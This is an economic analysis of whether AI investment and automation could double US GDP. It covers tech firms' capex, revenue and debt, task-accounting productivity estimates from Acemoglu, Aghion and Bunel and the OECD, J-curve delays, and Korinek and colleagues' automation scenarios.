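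The assumed capital share has a large effect too. The model calculates how much AI capital must earn, then multiplies by three to get the sector's output, because it assumes that capital earns one third of output. But data centres employ few people once they are open, so the capital share there may be well above one third. If it were two thirds, the same required earnings would imply half as much output, and the moderate gain would fall to about 2.7 percent.

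### What would have to be earned if spending continued

A simpler calculation works without the model of booms. Suppose the five firms kept investing $1,090 billion a year and a quarter of their capital wore out each year. Their capital would grow to $4.4 trillion, at which point the yearly investment would just replace what wore out. If each dollar of capital has to earn 40 cents a year, that stock would have to earn about $1.7 trillion a year, or 5 percent of GDP. About $1.1 trillion of this would pay for replacing old equipment, a cost that GDP does not subtract.

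These amounts are close to the transformative scenario, in which the firms invest $1.2 trillion a year and AI capital earns $1.8 trillion. Spending at the 2027 rate therefore makes sense in the long run only if a second boom arrives. In the moderate scenario, the firms need $441 billion a year to maintain their capital, so capex would fall by about 60 percent from its 2027 level. Their capital stock at the end of 2027, $2.2 trillion, would also exceed the $1.8 trillion that the moderate scenario can support.

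So even if AI pays off as the model requires, the result could look like a bust. Jessica Wachter expects a "massive slowdown in investment" if people conclude that no further booms are coming. GDP would stay higher than it would have been without AI, but the gap would stop growing.

### Can investment plans be trusted?

This inference assumes that firms invest sensibly. If managers are too optimistic about AI, their spending is evidence only of what they believe. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed at the time. According to Wachter and Wachter, investment in that boom peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP, and they forecast that AI investment will be 2.4 percent in 2026. They write that the productivity boom is visible in investment data "but not yet in productivity data", and that if it never comes, the build-out will be the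 largest misallocation of capital in history.

Jessica Wachter thinks the investment is more likely to be sound. On The Capitol Forum's call, she argued that the largest US companies have mostly allocated capital well over the past 20 years, and that public companies have tripled their productivity before, though rarely companies this large or several at once. The host disagreed, pointing out that Meta had lost heavily on virtual reality and that many of these firms had grown by buying competitors. A good record in search engines or online retail is also weak evidence about AI, because the firms have never invested on this scale.

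Firms can also overbuild when each acts rationally. If the winner of a race takes most of the market, each competitor may invest as though it will win, and together they may build more than the market can use. Wachter and Wachter address this possibility by repeating their calculation for each firm, using only its own capex and treating it as if it expected to be the only survivor in 2027. They find that the implied boom is large even for a single firm. Productivity would have to rise by a factor of 2.0 at Amazon, 2.5 at Meta, 3.1 at Alphabet, 3.6 at Microsoft and 6.1 at Oracle.

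But this doesn't answer the objection. The factor for the whole sector is the average of the five firms' factors, weighted by their starting capital, so splitting the calculation up was bound to give similar numbers. The split calculation also can't be used to tell whether Microsoft and Oracle are both counting on the same customers. Wachter and Wachter accept that if some of the firms fail, there will be less AI capital and GDP will grow by less than in their scenarios.

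Firms may also invest too little. Cautious managers may prefer to protect an existing business, and a monopolist would hold back capacity to keep prices high. In either case the true boom would be larger than 2.7. Jessica Wachter sees little sign of monopoly in the current race, since the companies are "viciously competing". The model leaves out the possibility of a government rescue, which has the opposite effect because firms that expect one can take risks that their own forecasts don't justify.

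Even wasteful investment booms can leave something useful behind. US railway companies eventually abandoned about 63 percent of their peak mileage, but most of the decline came decades later, as cars and motorways spread. Between 1850 and 1910, which Wachter and Wachter call the railroad era, GDP per person rose to 2.8 times its initial level, but this was growth of only 1.7 percent a year. Most AI hardware will wear out in far less than 60 years, so its owners have much less time to find customers than railway companies had.

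### Revenue so far

In the moderate scenario, the annual earnings of AI capital have to rise from about $240 billion before the boom to $680 billion. Revenue is growing fast enough to make this plausible. Microsoft's total revenue rose by 19 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and revenue from Azure, its cloud business, rose by 48 percent to $33.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Meta's revenue rose by 26 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). A company growing by 19 percent a year needs 5.7 years to multiply its revenue by 2.7, and one growing by 26 percent needs 4.3 years. Both are shorter than the seven years from the start of 2024 to the end of 2030.

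The $1.7 trillion needed to sustain the 2027 rate of spending is much further away. It is about seven times what the five firms' capital earned before the boom, and reaching it would take more than eight years at 26 percent annual growth. These comparisons also understate the gap, because revenue has to cover electricity, salaries and other costs before any of it counts as a return on capital, and much of that revenue comes from older products such as advertising and office software.

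Revenue from AI alone is smaller. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year in early 2026, 123 percent more than a year earlier. If each dollar invested has to earn 40 cents a year, the $170 billion that Microsoft plans to invest in 2026 would have to earn $68 billion a year. Some of that investment serves ordinary cloud customers, but AI revenue would probably still have to double to pay for a single year's investment. At its recent growth rate, that would take less than a year.

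Cloud companies can also point to signed contracts. Microsoft's commercial customers have committed to $677 billion of future purchases, 73 percent more than a year earlier, and Oracle's backlog is $664 billion. Microsoft's chief financial officer says demand still exceeds supply. Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the computing capacity (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

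This kind of contract moves the risk from the cloud company to its customer without removing it. Anthropic has to pay with money from its own sales or from investors, and so does OpenAI, whose plans to use Amazon's chips are part of the basis for the 2027 capex estimate. If AI developers have overestimated demand, the cloud companies' order books reflect the same mistake, so the backlog is not independent evidence that the investment will be profitable.

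### Shrinking cash flow and rising debt

Until recently, most of the large firms could pay for data centres from their existing profits, but this is becoming harder. The combined free cash flow (the cash generated after paying for capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald. In the latest quarter, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft, which expects its free cash flow to stay positive through its financial year ending in June 2027.

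The firms have also committed to spending further ahead. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, compared with the $332 billion that Wachter and Wachter found in its March accounts. It had agreed to a further $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These commitments are stronger evidence of what managers believe than an annual forecast, which they can change at the next earnings call. The commitments also make it more expensive to stop investing if demand is lower than expected.

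Oracle is the most exposed of the five. In the quarter to August 2026, it had capex of $28.5 billion and revenue of $19.3 billion. Its debt had reached $125 billion and its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), which adds that Oracle has less cash and a lower credit rating than its larger competitors. Some customers pay in advance or supply their own chips, so Oracle expects to fund no more than $70 billion of the $90 to $95 billion planned for its financial year. Its chief financial officer says that each data centre generates plenty of cash once it is running at scale.

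If the forecasts are wrong and a firm has invested its own profits, its shareholders bear the loss. A firm that borrowed must also keep paying interest on a half-empty data centre, and if it defaults, the loss passes to its lenders. Wachter and Wachter expect that a serious overestimate of AI's productivity would lead to falling share prices, missed interest payments and perhaps bankruptcies. Firms would then let their AI capital shrink, which would reduce the extra GDP.

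### How far the scenarios are from a doubling

The 58 percent in the singularity scenario is only AI's contribution. Wachter and Wachter expect ordinary growth of about 19 percent over the same seven years. Compounding the two gives an economy 88 percent larger than in 2023, and part of that growth has already happened. Much of the scenario's gain would probably come after 2030, because its last boom arrives that year and Wachter and Wachter assume that each year firms close only a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want.

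In the model, AI alone would double GDP only after a third additional boom, which would raise the gain to about 160 percent. Wachter and Wachter calculate that Dario Amodei's prediction of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would also take about three further booms after 2027. They interpret it as 300 million additional workers, each producing $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total.

Larger booms could also double GDP. If each one multiplied productivity by 3.5, the figure that allows for the timing of the spending, two more would eventually add nearly 130 percent to GDP. But the AI sector would then need about $26 trillion of capital, and replacing a quarter of it every year would cost $6.6 trillion, more than all US private fixed investment in 2026. Even the singularity scenario requires about 1,000 gigawatts of data centre capacity, at a cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, and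 the paper cites another estimate as high as $40 billion.

Booms become much rarer in the model after 2030. Wachter and Wachter infer from share prices that the chance of one is then about 4 percent a year. In simulations that start from the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30 percent to GDP by 2050, and at least 58 percent in the highest tenth. In simulations that start from the singularity scenario, the average gain by 2050 is 231 percent.

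All these estimates leave out any benefit that AI's customers don't pay for. Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 for an AI service that saves it $5,000 of work. The model counts the $1,000 as output of the AI sector but not the other $4,000, because it assumes that the rest of the economy grows no faster than before. Jessica Wachter agreed on the call that this makes the GDP estimates too low. The size of the uncounted benefit depends on which tasks AI makes cheaper and by how much, and capex figures don't show either. Another error pushes the estimates up, because the model treats all of the AI sector's output as an addition to GDP, even when customers pay for it by spending less on other suppliers.

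## How much can AI add by making tasks cheaper?

Economists try to include benefits not counted in capex figures by estimating how many tasks AI can help with, how often people will use it, and how much each use saves. Most of their estimates of the extra productivity growth fall between about 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points a year. Even the top of that range would leave GDP far short of doubling in a decade.

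### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to add up cost savings across an economy. When an activity becomes cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the percentage saving multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. For example, suppose firms in a $30 trillion economy spend $1 trillion a year on paperwork, and AI makes it 30 percent cheaper. They save $300 billion, or 1 percent of GDP. The people and machines this frees can produce something else worth about $300 billion. In a competitive economy, what firms pay for them matches what they could add elsewhere, so we can do the calculation without knowing where they go.

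Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of this theorem to AI, and many later estimates use the same method, often called task accounting. As Korinek and colleagues write it,

rise in TFP ≈ labour share × affected share × diffusion × saving per use

The labour share appears because AI affects only the tasks that workers do. The affected share is the part of that work AI can help with, and multiplying by diffusion gives the part for which people actually use it. Korinek and colleagues measure the saving as a fall in the natural logarithm of the cost, so a saving of 0.45 means the cost falls by 36 percent. For small savings, the fall in the logarithm and the percentage fall are nearly the same.

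In the middle one of their three scenarios, AI affects 30 percent of tasks at the start of 2030, people use it for 40 percent of the instances, and each use saves 0.45:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

TFP is therefore about 3 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and the whole gain comes from the 12 percent of work that people do with AI or hand over to it. If the capital stock then grew as fast as output, GDP would be about 5.5 percent higher. This is a rise in the level of output, so AI adds nothing more to growth once it has stopped spreading and stopped getting cheaper.

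### The same formula with different inputs

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used Acemoglu's formula with a different reading of the evidence and got a result ten times as large. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, got a result between the two. Their first estimate, summarised in *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), comes from a more detailed model with many industries. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) reduced that model's inputs to the simple form used in Acemoglu's formula, and the table uses this simplified version. Most of the other figures come from a comparison on the MIT Stone Center's web page *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

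| Input | Acemoglu | Filippucci and colleagues, simplified | Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of those where firms use it | 23% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Saving per use | 27% | 30% | 0.45 in logs (36%) | 40% |
| Labour share | 0.535 | not applied | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Total rise in TFP | 0.7% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
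| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| Points of TFP growth per year | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's comes from three inputs. Their shares of affected tasks differ by a factor of 3, their shares of profitable uses by 2.2 and their savings by 1.5, which together make a gap of about tenfold.

The 20 percent comes from a study that rated thousands of tasks by whether a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time they take. Aghion and Bunel prefer a study based on the abilities each job requires, which puts 60 percent of US work within AI's reach. They acknowledge that this study doesn't measure shares of GDP, which the formula requires. The 60 percent may also be too high, since AI can have abilities that a job requires without being able to do most of the work. But the 20 percent is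 probably too low by now, since the tasks were rated in 2023, based on the models of that time.

Acemoglu's figure for profitable uses comes from research on computer vision, the analysis of images. At the prices of the time, US firms would have saved money by using AI for only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel object that this share will not stay constant for ten years. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, as they had recently, about half of the tasks become profitable within a decade. If costs fall by 50 percent a year, about 80 percent do. Their argument seems the better one, since Carollo and colleagues, economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI models three times as efficient every year. However, firms would still have to pay to retrain staff and rewrite procedures, even if computing became much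 cheaper.

Acemoglu estimated the saving per use by averaging two experiments, one with customer service agents and one with professional writers. Aghion and Bunel added a third with programmers, in which the saving was larger, and used a later, higher figure for the customer service agents. When they combined the lowest plausible value of every input, they got 0.07 points a year, the same as Acemoglu. The highest plausible values gave 1.24 points.

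AI can affect a large share of jobs and still raise GDP only modestly. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI could automate at least half of the activities in 42 percent of current jobs. Yet the same analysis projects that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, according to Wells's Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (2026).

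### The OECD's estimates

The full OECD model gives higher figures than its simplified version. In 2024, Filippucci and colleagues estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years. The difference is partly because savings in one industry also lower costs in others. If AI makes accounting cheaper, for instance, every firm that hires an accountant benefits.

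They also don't multiply the saving by the labour share. They count all of it as a gain in TFP because an employee who finishes a report sooner also frees a desk and a computer. Multiplying by a labour share of 0.6 would lower the estimates by 40 percent. Korinek and colleagues do multiply by the labour share because in their model AI lowers only the cost of tasks done by labour.

Later OECD estimates are somewhat higher. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, forecast that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity, or output per worker, in the United States. Labour productivity rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more. Another 2025 paper put the TFP gain at 0.3 to 0.7 points a year. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*,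 put it at up to 0.9 points after calculating it separately for each of 65 US industries.

The range for labour productivity is wide mostly because the scenarios differ in how fast AI spreads. The OECD economists assume that it will spread slowly at first, then faster, and slowly again once most firms have it. They base the speed on the spread of electricity in the slow scenario, computers and the internet in the medium one, and mobile phones in the fast one. On these assumptions, 30 to about 60 percent of US firms will use AI in their core business by 2034. The medium and fast scenarios also allow for software that extends what language models can do. AI can speed up 50 to 80 percent of tasks in finance, software and professional services, but only 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction.

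If AI added 1.3 points a year to growth, output would be about 14 percent higher after ten years than without it. US growth would be 3.3 percent a year instead of 2, and GDP would double in 21 years rather than 35 if the extra growth lasted that long. Bontadini and colleagues mention a much higher estimate of 3.5 points a year, from the consulting firm McKinsey. Ten years of that would raise output by about 42 percent, less than half the gain needed to double it.

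### What would the inputs have to be for GDP to double?

The formula can also be run backwards. If capital doubles along with GDP, TFP has to rise by 52 percent, or 0.42 on the logarithmic scale. Dividing by the labour share of 0.6 gives

affected share × diffusion × saving per use ≈ 0.69

which is the natural logarithm of 2. Acemoglu's inputs give a product of 0.012, and those of Aghion and Bunel give 0.12. The middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues gives 0.054, about one thirteenth of what a doubling requires.

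The more widely people use AI, the less it has to save on each task:

| Share of labour's tasks done with AI | Required saving, in logs | Required fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.92 | 60% |
| 50% | 1.39 | 75% |
| 30% | 2.31 | 90% |
| 12% | 5.78 | 99.7% |

If people used AI for half of the work they do now, each task they used it for would have to become about 75 percent cheaper. That is roughly twice the percentage saving in the middle scenario, and it would apply to four times as much work.

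The last row of the table can't be right. Tasks that make up 12 percent of labour costs account for only about 7 percent of all costs, so even if AI did them for nothing, firms would save about 7 percent of what they spend today, which is far too little to double output. The formula fails here because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. It treats each task's share of total spending as fixed, but when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a task's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and further savings on it add less to output.

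The error is minor for small gains. In the middle scenario, the exact rise is 2.9 percent instead of 3.2. But the error becomes serious for a doubling. Suppose the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions. Making half of labour's tasks 75 percent cheaper would then free 37.5 percent of workers' time, and spreading that time over all tasks would raise output by 60 percent instead of 100. So 75 percent is closer to the minimum cost reduction needed for a doubling than to a realistic estimate of it.

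The formula can also underestimate the gain in output. It counts only the saving on each task, but a firm that replaces workers with machines also adds to the economy's capital and frees the workers for other jobs. If capital is plentiful, automation can raise output by more than the cost saving.

### How many firms use AI, and how much?

Estimates of business adoption vary widely because researchers count different things. Wells cites a Stanford University figure that 78 percent of businesses used AI in 2024, up from 55 percent a year earlier. But Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimate in *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI* that only about 4 percent of firms in OECD countries used it intensively in core activities, such as producing goods and services, in 2024. An office where one person sometimes drafts an email with a chatbot would count as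 an adopter in many surveys, even though its costs have barely changed.

Intensive use matters far more for the formula. US firms have adopted AI quickly since 2024, but Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that most firms were still using it lightly or not at all. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios in mid-2026 with an affected share of 14 percent and diffusion of 10 percent, which implies that people used AI for about 1.4 percent of the work. The 14 percent reflects the share of working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It gives half weight to uses in which Claude only assists, and it is a rough guide to AI in general, since workers use other models too. The 10 percent is based on US Census Bureau surveys of firms.

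Based on these two numbers, diffusion currently seems to be a tighter limit than capability. The affected share is already more than two thirds of the 20 percent that Acemoglu assumed for a whole decade, although the two measures differ. But for half of all work to involve AI, as in the example above, AI use would have to grow about 36-fold. More capable models would not achieve that by themselves if firms kept using them for only a small part of the work they could do.

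### How much time does AI save?

The evidence on savings is stronger, because researchers have compared workers who had AI with similar workers who did not. *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, by the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief, reviews seven such studies. Some measured time saved and others measured extra output, which are different quantities. A writer who needs 40 percent less time for each report can produce 67 percent more reports, since 1/0.6 = 1.67. The last column of the table puts all seven results on the same scale.

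| Work | Reported effect | Equivalent rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 15% more output | 15% |
| Professional writing | 40% less time | 67% |
| Emails and other short texts | 29% less time | 41% |
| Business consulting | 39% better results | 39% |
| Coding, US freelancers | 56% less time | 126% |
| Coding, three companies | 26% more output | 26% |
| Coding, Ant Group in China | 0.53 in logs | 70% |

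Without the coding studies, the average gain is 31 percent as reported and 41 percent on the common scale. Filippucci and colleagues therefore describe their assumption of 30 percent as conservative. Acemoglu, as well as Aghion and Bunel, also understate the savings by using the percentage of time saved instead of the change in logs. A 40 percent cut in time is 0.51 in logs, but correcting this would raise their results by no more than about half.

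These savings may not hold across the economy. Researchers tend to choose tasks that suit AI, and a firm gains little when an employee finishes early and then waits for a colleague's approval. The experiments also left out meetings, decisions and other work that makes up much of an office job. On the other hand, they took place between 2020 and 2023, and the models available in 2026 are far more capable. Korinek and colleagues drew on trials published in 2025 and 2026 to estimate a saving of 26 to 36 percent (0.30 to 0.45 in logs) in mid-2026. Those figures are not much higher than the early ones, perhaps because they deduct the cost of checking the output and paying for the AI.

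### Does AI show up in productivity statistics yet?

Multiplying the values for mid-2026 gives a rise in TFP of only 0.25 to 0.4 percent:

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0025 and 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.0038

Spread over the roughly two years since 2024, this is 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, too little to stand out in the statistics. Wells reports that US labour productivity rose by 2.2 percent in 2025, compared with 1.4 percent a year over the previous decade. Before the official number appeared, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson had estimated 2.7 percent and suggested that AI was beginning to raise productivity. His estimate and the official figure differ by half a percentage point, which is more than the whole effect that these inputs imply.

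Most executives have not noticed a difference either. Wells describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which just under 70 percent of firms reported using AI but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity. Executives may overlook small improvements, and many of these firms probably use AI only occasionally. The survey still makes it hard to believe that AI had already produced large gains across the economy.

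Carollo and colleagues similarly find in aggregate data that AI has had a small effect on productivity growth so far. They conclude that the recent pickup in growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, but they expect AI's effects to become large and lasting.

Bontadini and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that AI is already visible in US productivity. They calculate that labour productivity grew 2 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, and that software and software research accounted for half of that growth. This was up from 0.8 percent a year between 2012 and 2017, and software also accounted for half of the increase.

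To get these figures, Bontadini and colleagues divide the economy into firms that create knowledge, such as software, research and designs, and firms that use it. Better methods of writing software directly raise the productivity of the firms that produce it. Other firms then buy more and better software, which makes their workers more productive. The researchers see AI as a new method of making software, because the computer learns from data what programmers once had to write by hand.

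But their calculation covers all software, including payroll systems and online shops that have little to do with AI. They connect the acceleration to AI mainly because it began around 2017, when Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Few firms used such models before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so language models can explain little of the growth in the first five of those seven years. Older forms of machine learning may have contributed, which would fit the Fed economists' finding, since that finding concerns generative AI. Neither result shows that the data-centre boom, which only began in 2024, has added to growth.

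Their objection to task accounting is more persuasive. The broader ratings of which tasks AI can speed up include some that would first require somebody to write additional software. Software is part of the capital stock, so some of the gains that economists record as higher TFP would require investment. Task accounting also concentrates on existing work and leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention. When Bontadini and colleagues include this effect, they estimate that AI could add up to 1 percentage point a year to US labour productivity growth in the long run. That is within the OECD's range and far too little to double GDP within a decade.

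### Why the gains may come years after the investment

Electricity did not raise factory productivity until about thirty years after its invention. As Aghion and Bunel explain, early factories ran all their machines from a single shaft turned by a water wheel or steam engine, so the machines had to stand in rows beside it. Replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor saved little, because the layout stayed the same. In the 1910s, manufacturers began to give each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line and much higher output.

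AI may require a similar reorganisation. A hospital that uses AI to draft discharge letters saves a few minutes per patient. It would save much more time if it redesigned its records so that the AI had the information it needed and staff only checked unusual cases. But cleaning up the data, retraining people and settling who is responsible for mistakes all take time.

While firms do this work, measured productivity can fall. The hospital pays its staff to redesign the system, but statisticians mostly don't count the new way of working as output. Brynjolfsson calls this a productivity J-curve, because the line on a graph dips and then rises. According to Wells, he estimates that for each dollar of visible investment in technology, firms spend 9 or 10 dollars on training, reorganisation and other intangible investments.

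If that ratio applied to the roughly $800 billion that the five largest technology firms are investing in 2026, it would require more than $7 trillion of other spending, almost a quarter of US GDP. The true figure would be lower, because some of their customers are abroad and some of the capacity replaces older equipment. But firms could hardly do even half that much reorganising in a year or two without disrupting their normal business. Most of today's AI chips would wear out before the reorganising was complete.

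Weak productivity figures today are consistent both with the J-curve, in which the gains from AI come later, and with AI being of little use to most firms. Faster growth in firms that reorganised early would be better evidence that AI will succeed.

Thirty years is not a fixed rule, and the date it implies depends on when the count starts. Aghion and Bunel start with the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expect the benefits in the next few years. Starting with ChatGPT would put them in the 2050s. AI also has some advantages over electricity. Filippucci and colleagues point out that it is getting cheaper and that anyone who can write a sentence can use a chatbot, although they still expect its use in core business activities to require major investment. Bontadini and colleagues note that software production already makes up about 4 percent of GDP in some countries. Steam engines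 took about a century to reach that share, so for most of that time even rapid improvements in them could add little to the economy as a whole.

A shorter delay would bring the gains forward without making them larger. In Europe, productivity growth rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent between 1921 and 1932, the period Aghion and Bunel identify with electricity. It then fell to 1.4 percent. If AI raised US growth by the same 1.3 points for as long, GDP would grow by nearly 50 percent over about 12 years, compared with 27 percent without the boost.

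## What changes if AI replaces workers?

Replacing workers could raise GDP by more than the task estimates suggest, because firms can build machines much faster than a country can add workers. How much more depends largely on how much work AI can take over and what the displaced workers do next. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, AI raises US GDP by at most 32 percent by 2030. In models where AI eventually does all work, the economy grows around 20 percent a year, but these models leave out much of what would slow that growth.

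### Capital that supplies its own labour

An accounting firm with ten accountants gains a lot from its first ten computers and very little from the next ten, because nobody is free to use them. Software that assists the accountants lets each of them serve more clients, but the number of accountants still limits how far the firm can grow. If the software can prepare the accounts by itself, the firm can take on more clients by buying more computing, and the second ten computers add as much as the first ten.

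The capital share measures how far AI has replaced workers across a whole economy. If the number of workers and productivity stay the same, doubling the capital stock multiplies output by 2 raised to the power of the capital share.

| Capital share | Rise in output when capital doubles | Fall in the return on an extra dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32% | 34% |
| 0.55 | 46% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 13% |
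| 1 | 100% | 0% |

At capital's current 0.4 share of income, doubling capital raises output by 32 percent and cuts the return on further investment by a third, so investors soon stop. If AI replaces workers and that share rises to 0.8, doubling capital raises output by 74 percent and cuts the return by only 13 percent. Doubling output would then take 2.4 times as much capital, compared with 5.7 times today.

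In the limiting case machines can do everything, and output grows in proportion to capital. The growth rate is then

growth = output per dollar of capital × share of output invested − depreciation

Growth could continue indefinitely without any rise in TFP, but it would not necessarily be fast. In the US economy without AI, as Korinek and colleagues describe it, a dollar of capital produces about 29 cents of output a year, investment takes about a quarter of output, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. Multiplying the first two numbers and subtracting the third gives growth of about 2 percent a year, the same as now. To grow by 15 percent a year, the economy would have to invest 70 percent of its output, or its machines would have to produce almost three times as much per dollar. Full automation makes rapid growth possible because returns no longer fall as investment rises, but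 the economy would still have to make the extra investment.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues model a much earlier stage, in which AI replaces some workers and others remain essential. Three of their five inputs come from task accounting: the affected share, diffusion and saving per use. The fourth is the share of AI's work that is automation rather than augmentation, and the fifth is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI takes over. Their modest scenario uses the ratio from an estimate that new tasks appeared about half as fast as automation removed old ones between 1987 and 2017.

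| Input in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion across those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per use | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the model, AI can take over tasks only in cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers and include managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers. As cognitive work becomes cheaper and the economy grows, demand rises for other workers, such as builders, cooks and drivers. Many people who lose office jobs therefore have to move into occupations they have never worked in.

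Switching between the two groups of jobs takes time. In normal times, an hour spent looking for work in the other group is only 17 percent as effective as an hour spent looking in one's own. The researchers derived this figure from how often unemployed Americans switch. They lower it to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, since a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician and many people would be trying to switch at once. Wages in cognitive jobs also fall slowly, each year closing half the gap to the level that would keep everyone employed, so employers lay people off in the meantime.

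| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
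| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment rate, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Anthropic likens the modest scenario to the effect of the internet. Growth in the substantial scenario is faster than in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom, when GDP grew by 4.7 percent. The extreme scenario has no precedent, yet GDP in 2030 is only 40 percent higher than in mid-2026. Total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital.

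The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The extreme scenario assumes that AI does 30 percent of the work people do now (60 percent of the instances of half of all tasks), but AI could do more, or do it more cheaply.

### Replacement compared with assistance

For the same saving, AI raises TFP equally whether it assists a worker or replaces one, but it raises GDP more when it replaces one. If AI did 30 percent of the work at the extreme scenario's saving but only assisted people, and workers could change occupation at once, solving the paper's equations gives GDP about 21 percent higher than without AI. If AI does nine tenths of that work alone, as in the extreme scenario, the gain is about 44 percent. Machines do more of the work in the second case, so they earn more and investors build more of them.

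The published figure of 32 percent is lower than 44 percent because displaced workers add to output only if they find other work. Suppose an insurer uses AI to replace 50 of its 100 claims handlers and processes the same number of claims at a lower cost. If the 50 people move to jobs in construction or care homes, the country gains houses or care and still has the same claims processed. If they stay unemployed, it has only the claims processed, and the saving goes to the insurer's shareholders or customers.

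Faster wage cuts would keep more people in work but add little to GDP. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain rises from 32 to 37 percent if wages are fully flexible and falls to 29 percent if they hardly adjust. With fully flexible wages, pay in cognitive jobs ends up 42 percent lower than without AI, and most displaced workers stay in cognitive occupations that have little work for them. Investors' willingness to supply capital matters more. The gain is 21 percent when capital is scarce and 43 percent when it is unlimited at today's return.

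By the same equations, GDP would be double what it would be without AI once AI did about 53 percent of the work people do now, or roughly five sixths of cognitive work. This assumes that workers could move freely and that AI saved as much per task as in the extreme scenario. Cognitive occupations would shrink from 62 percent of employment to about a quarter, and the other occupations would have to nearly double their workforce. It is hard to see how a country could train and rehire so many people within four or five years.

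This calculation, like the scenarios, leaves out robotics. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI does not affect physical work, and they end their analysis in 2030 largely because they do not expect that assumption to hold for much longer. If robots could also do construction and driving, output would depend less on retraining office workers, but those workers would also have fewer jobs to move into.

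### Full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes an economy in which machines eventually do all the work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task a person can. The two economists divide jobs into very small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to perform them. As computers steadily improve, machines take over tasks that need more and more computing.

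The outcome depends on whether human work has a maximum difficulty. If it has none, some tasks always remain for people. In the scenario closest to past experience, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and the economy grows by about 2 percent. If there is a maximum, machines reach it after 20 years in the baseline AGI scenario and after 5 in the aggressive one. Growth then settles at 18 percent a year, which doubles output about every four years. Both timelines come from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI could be 5 to 20 years away.

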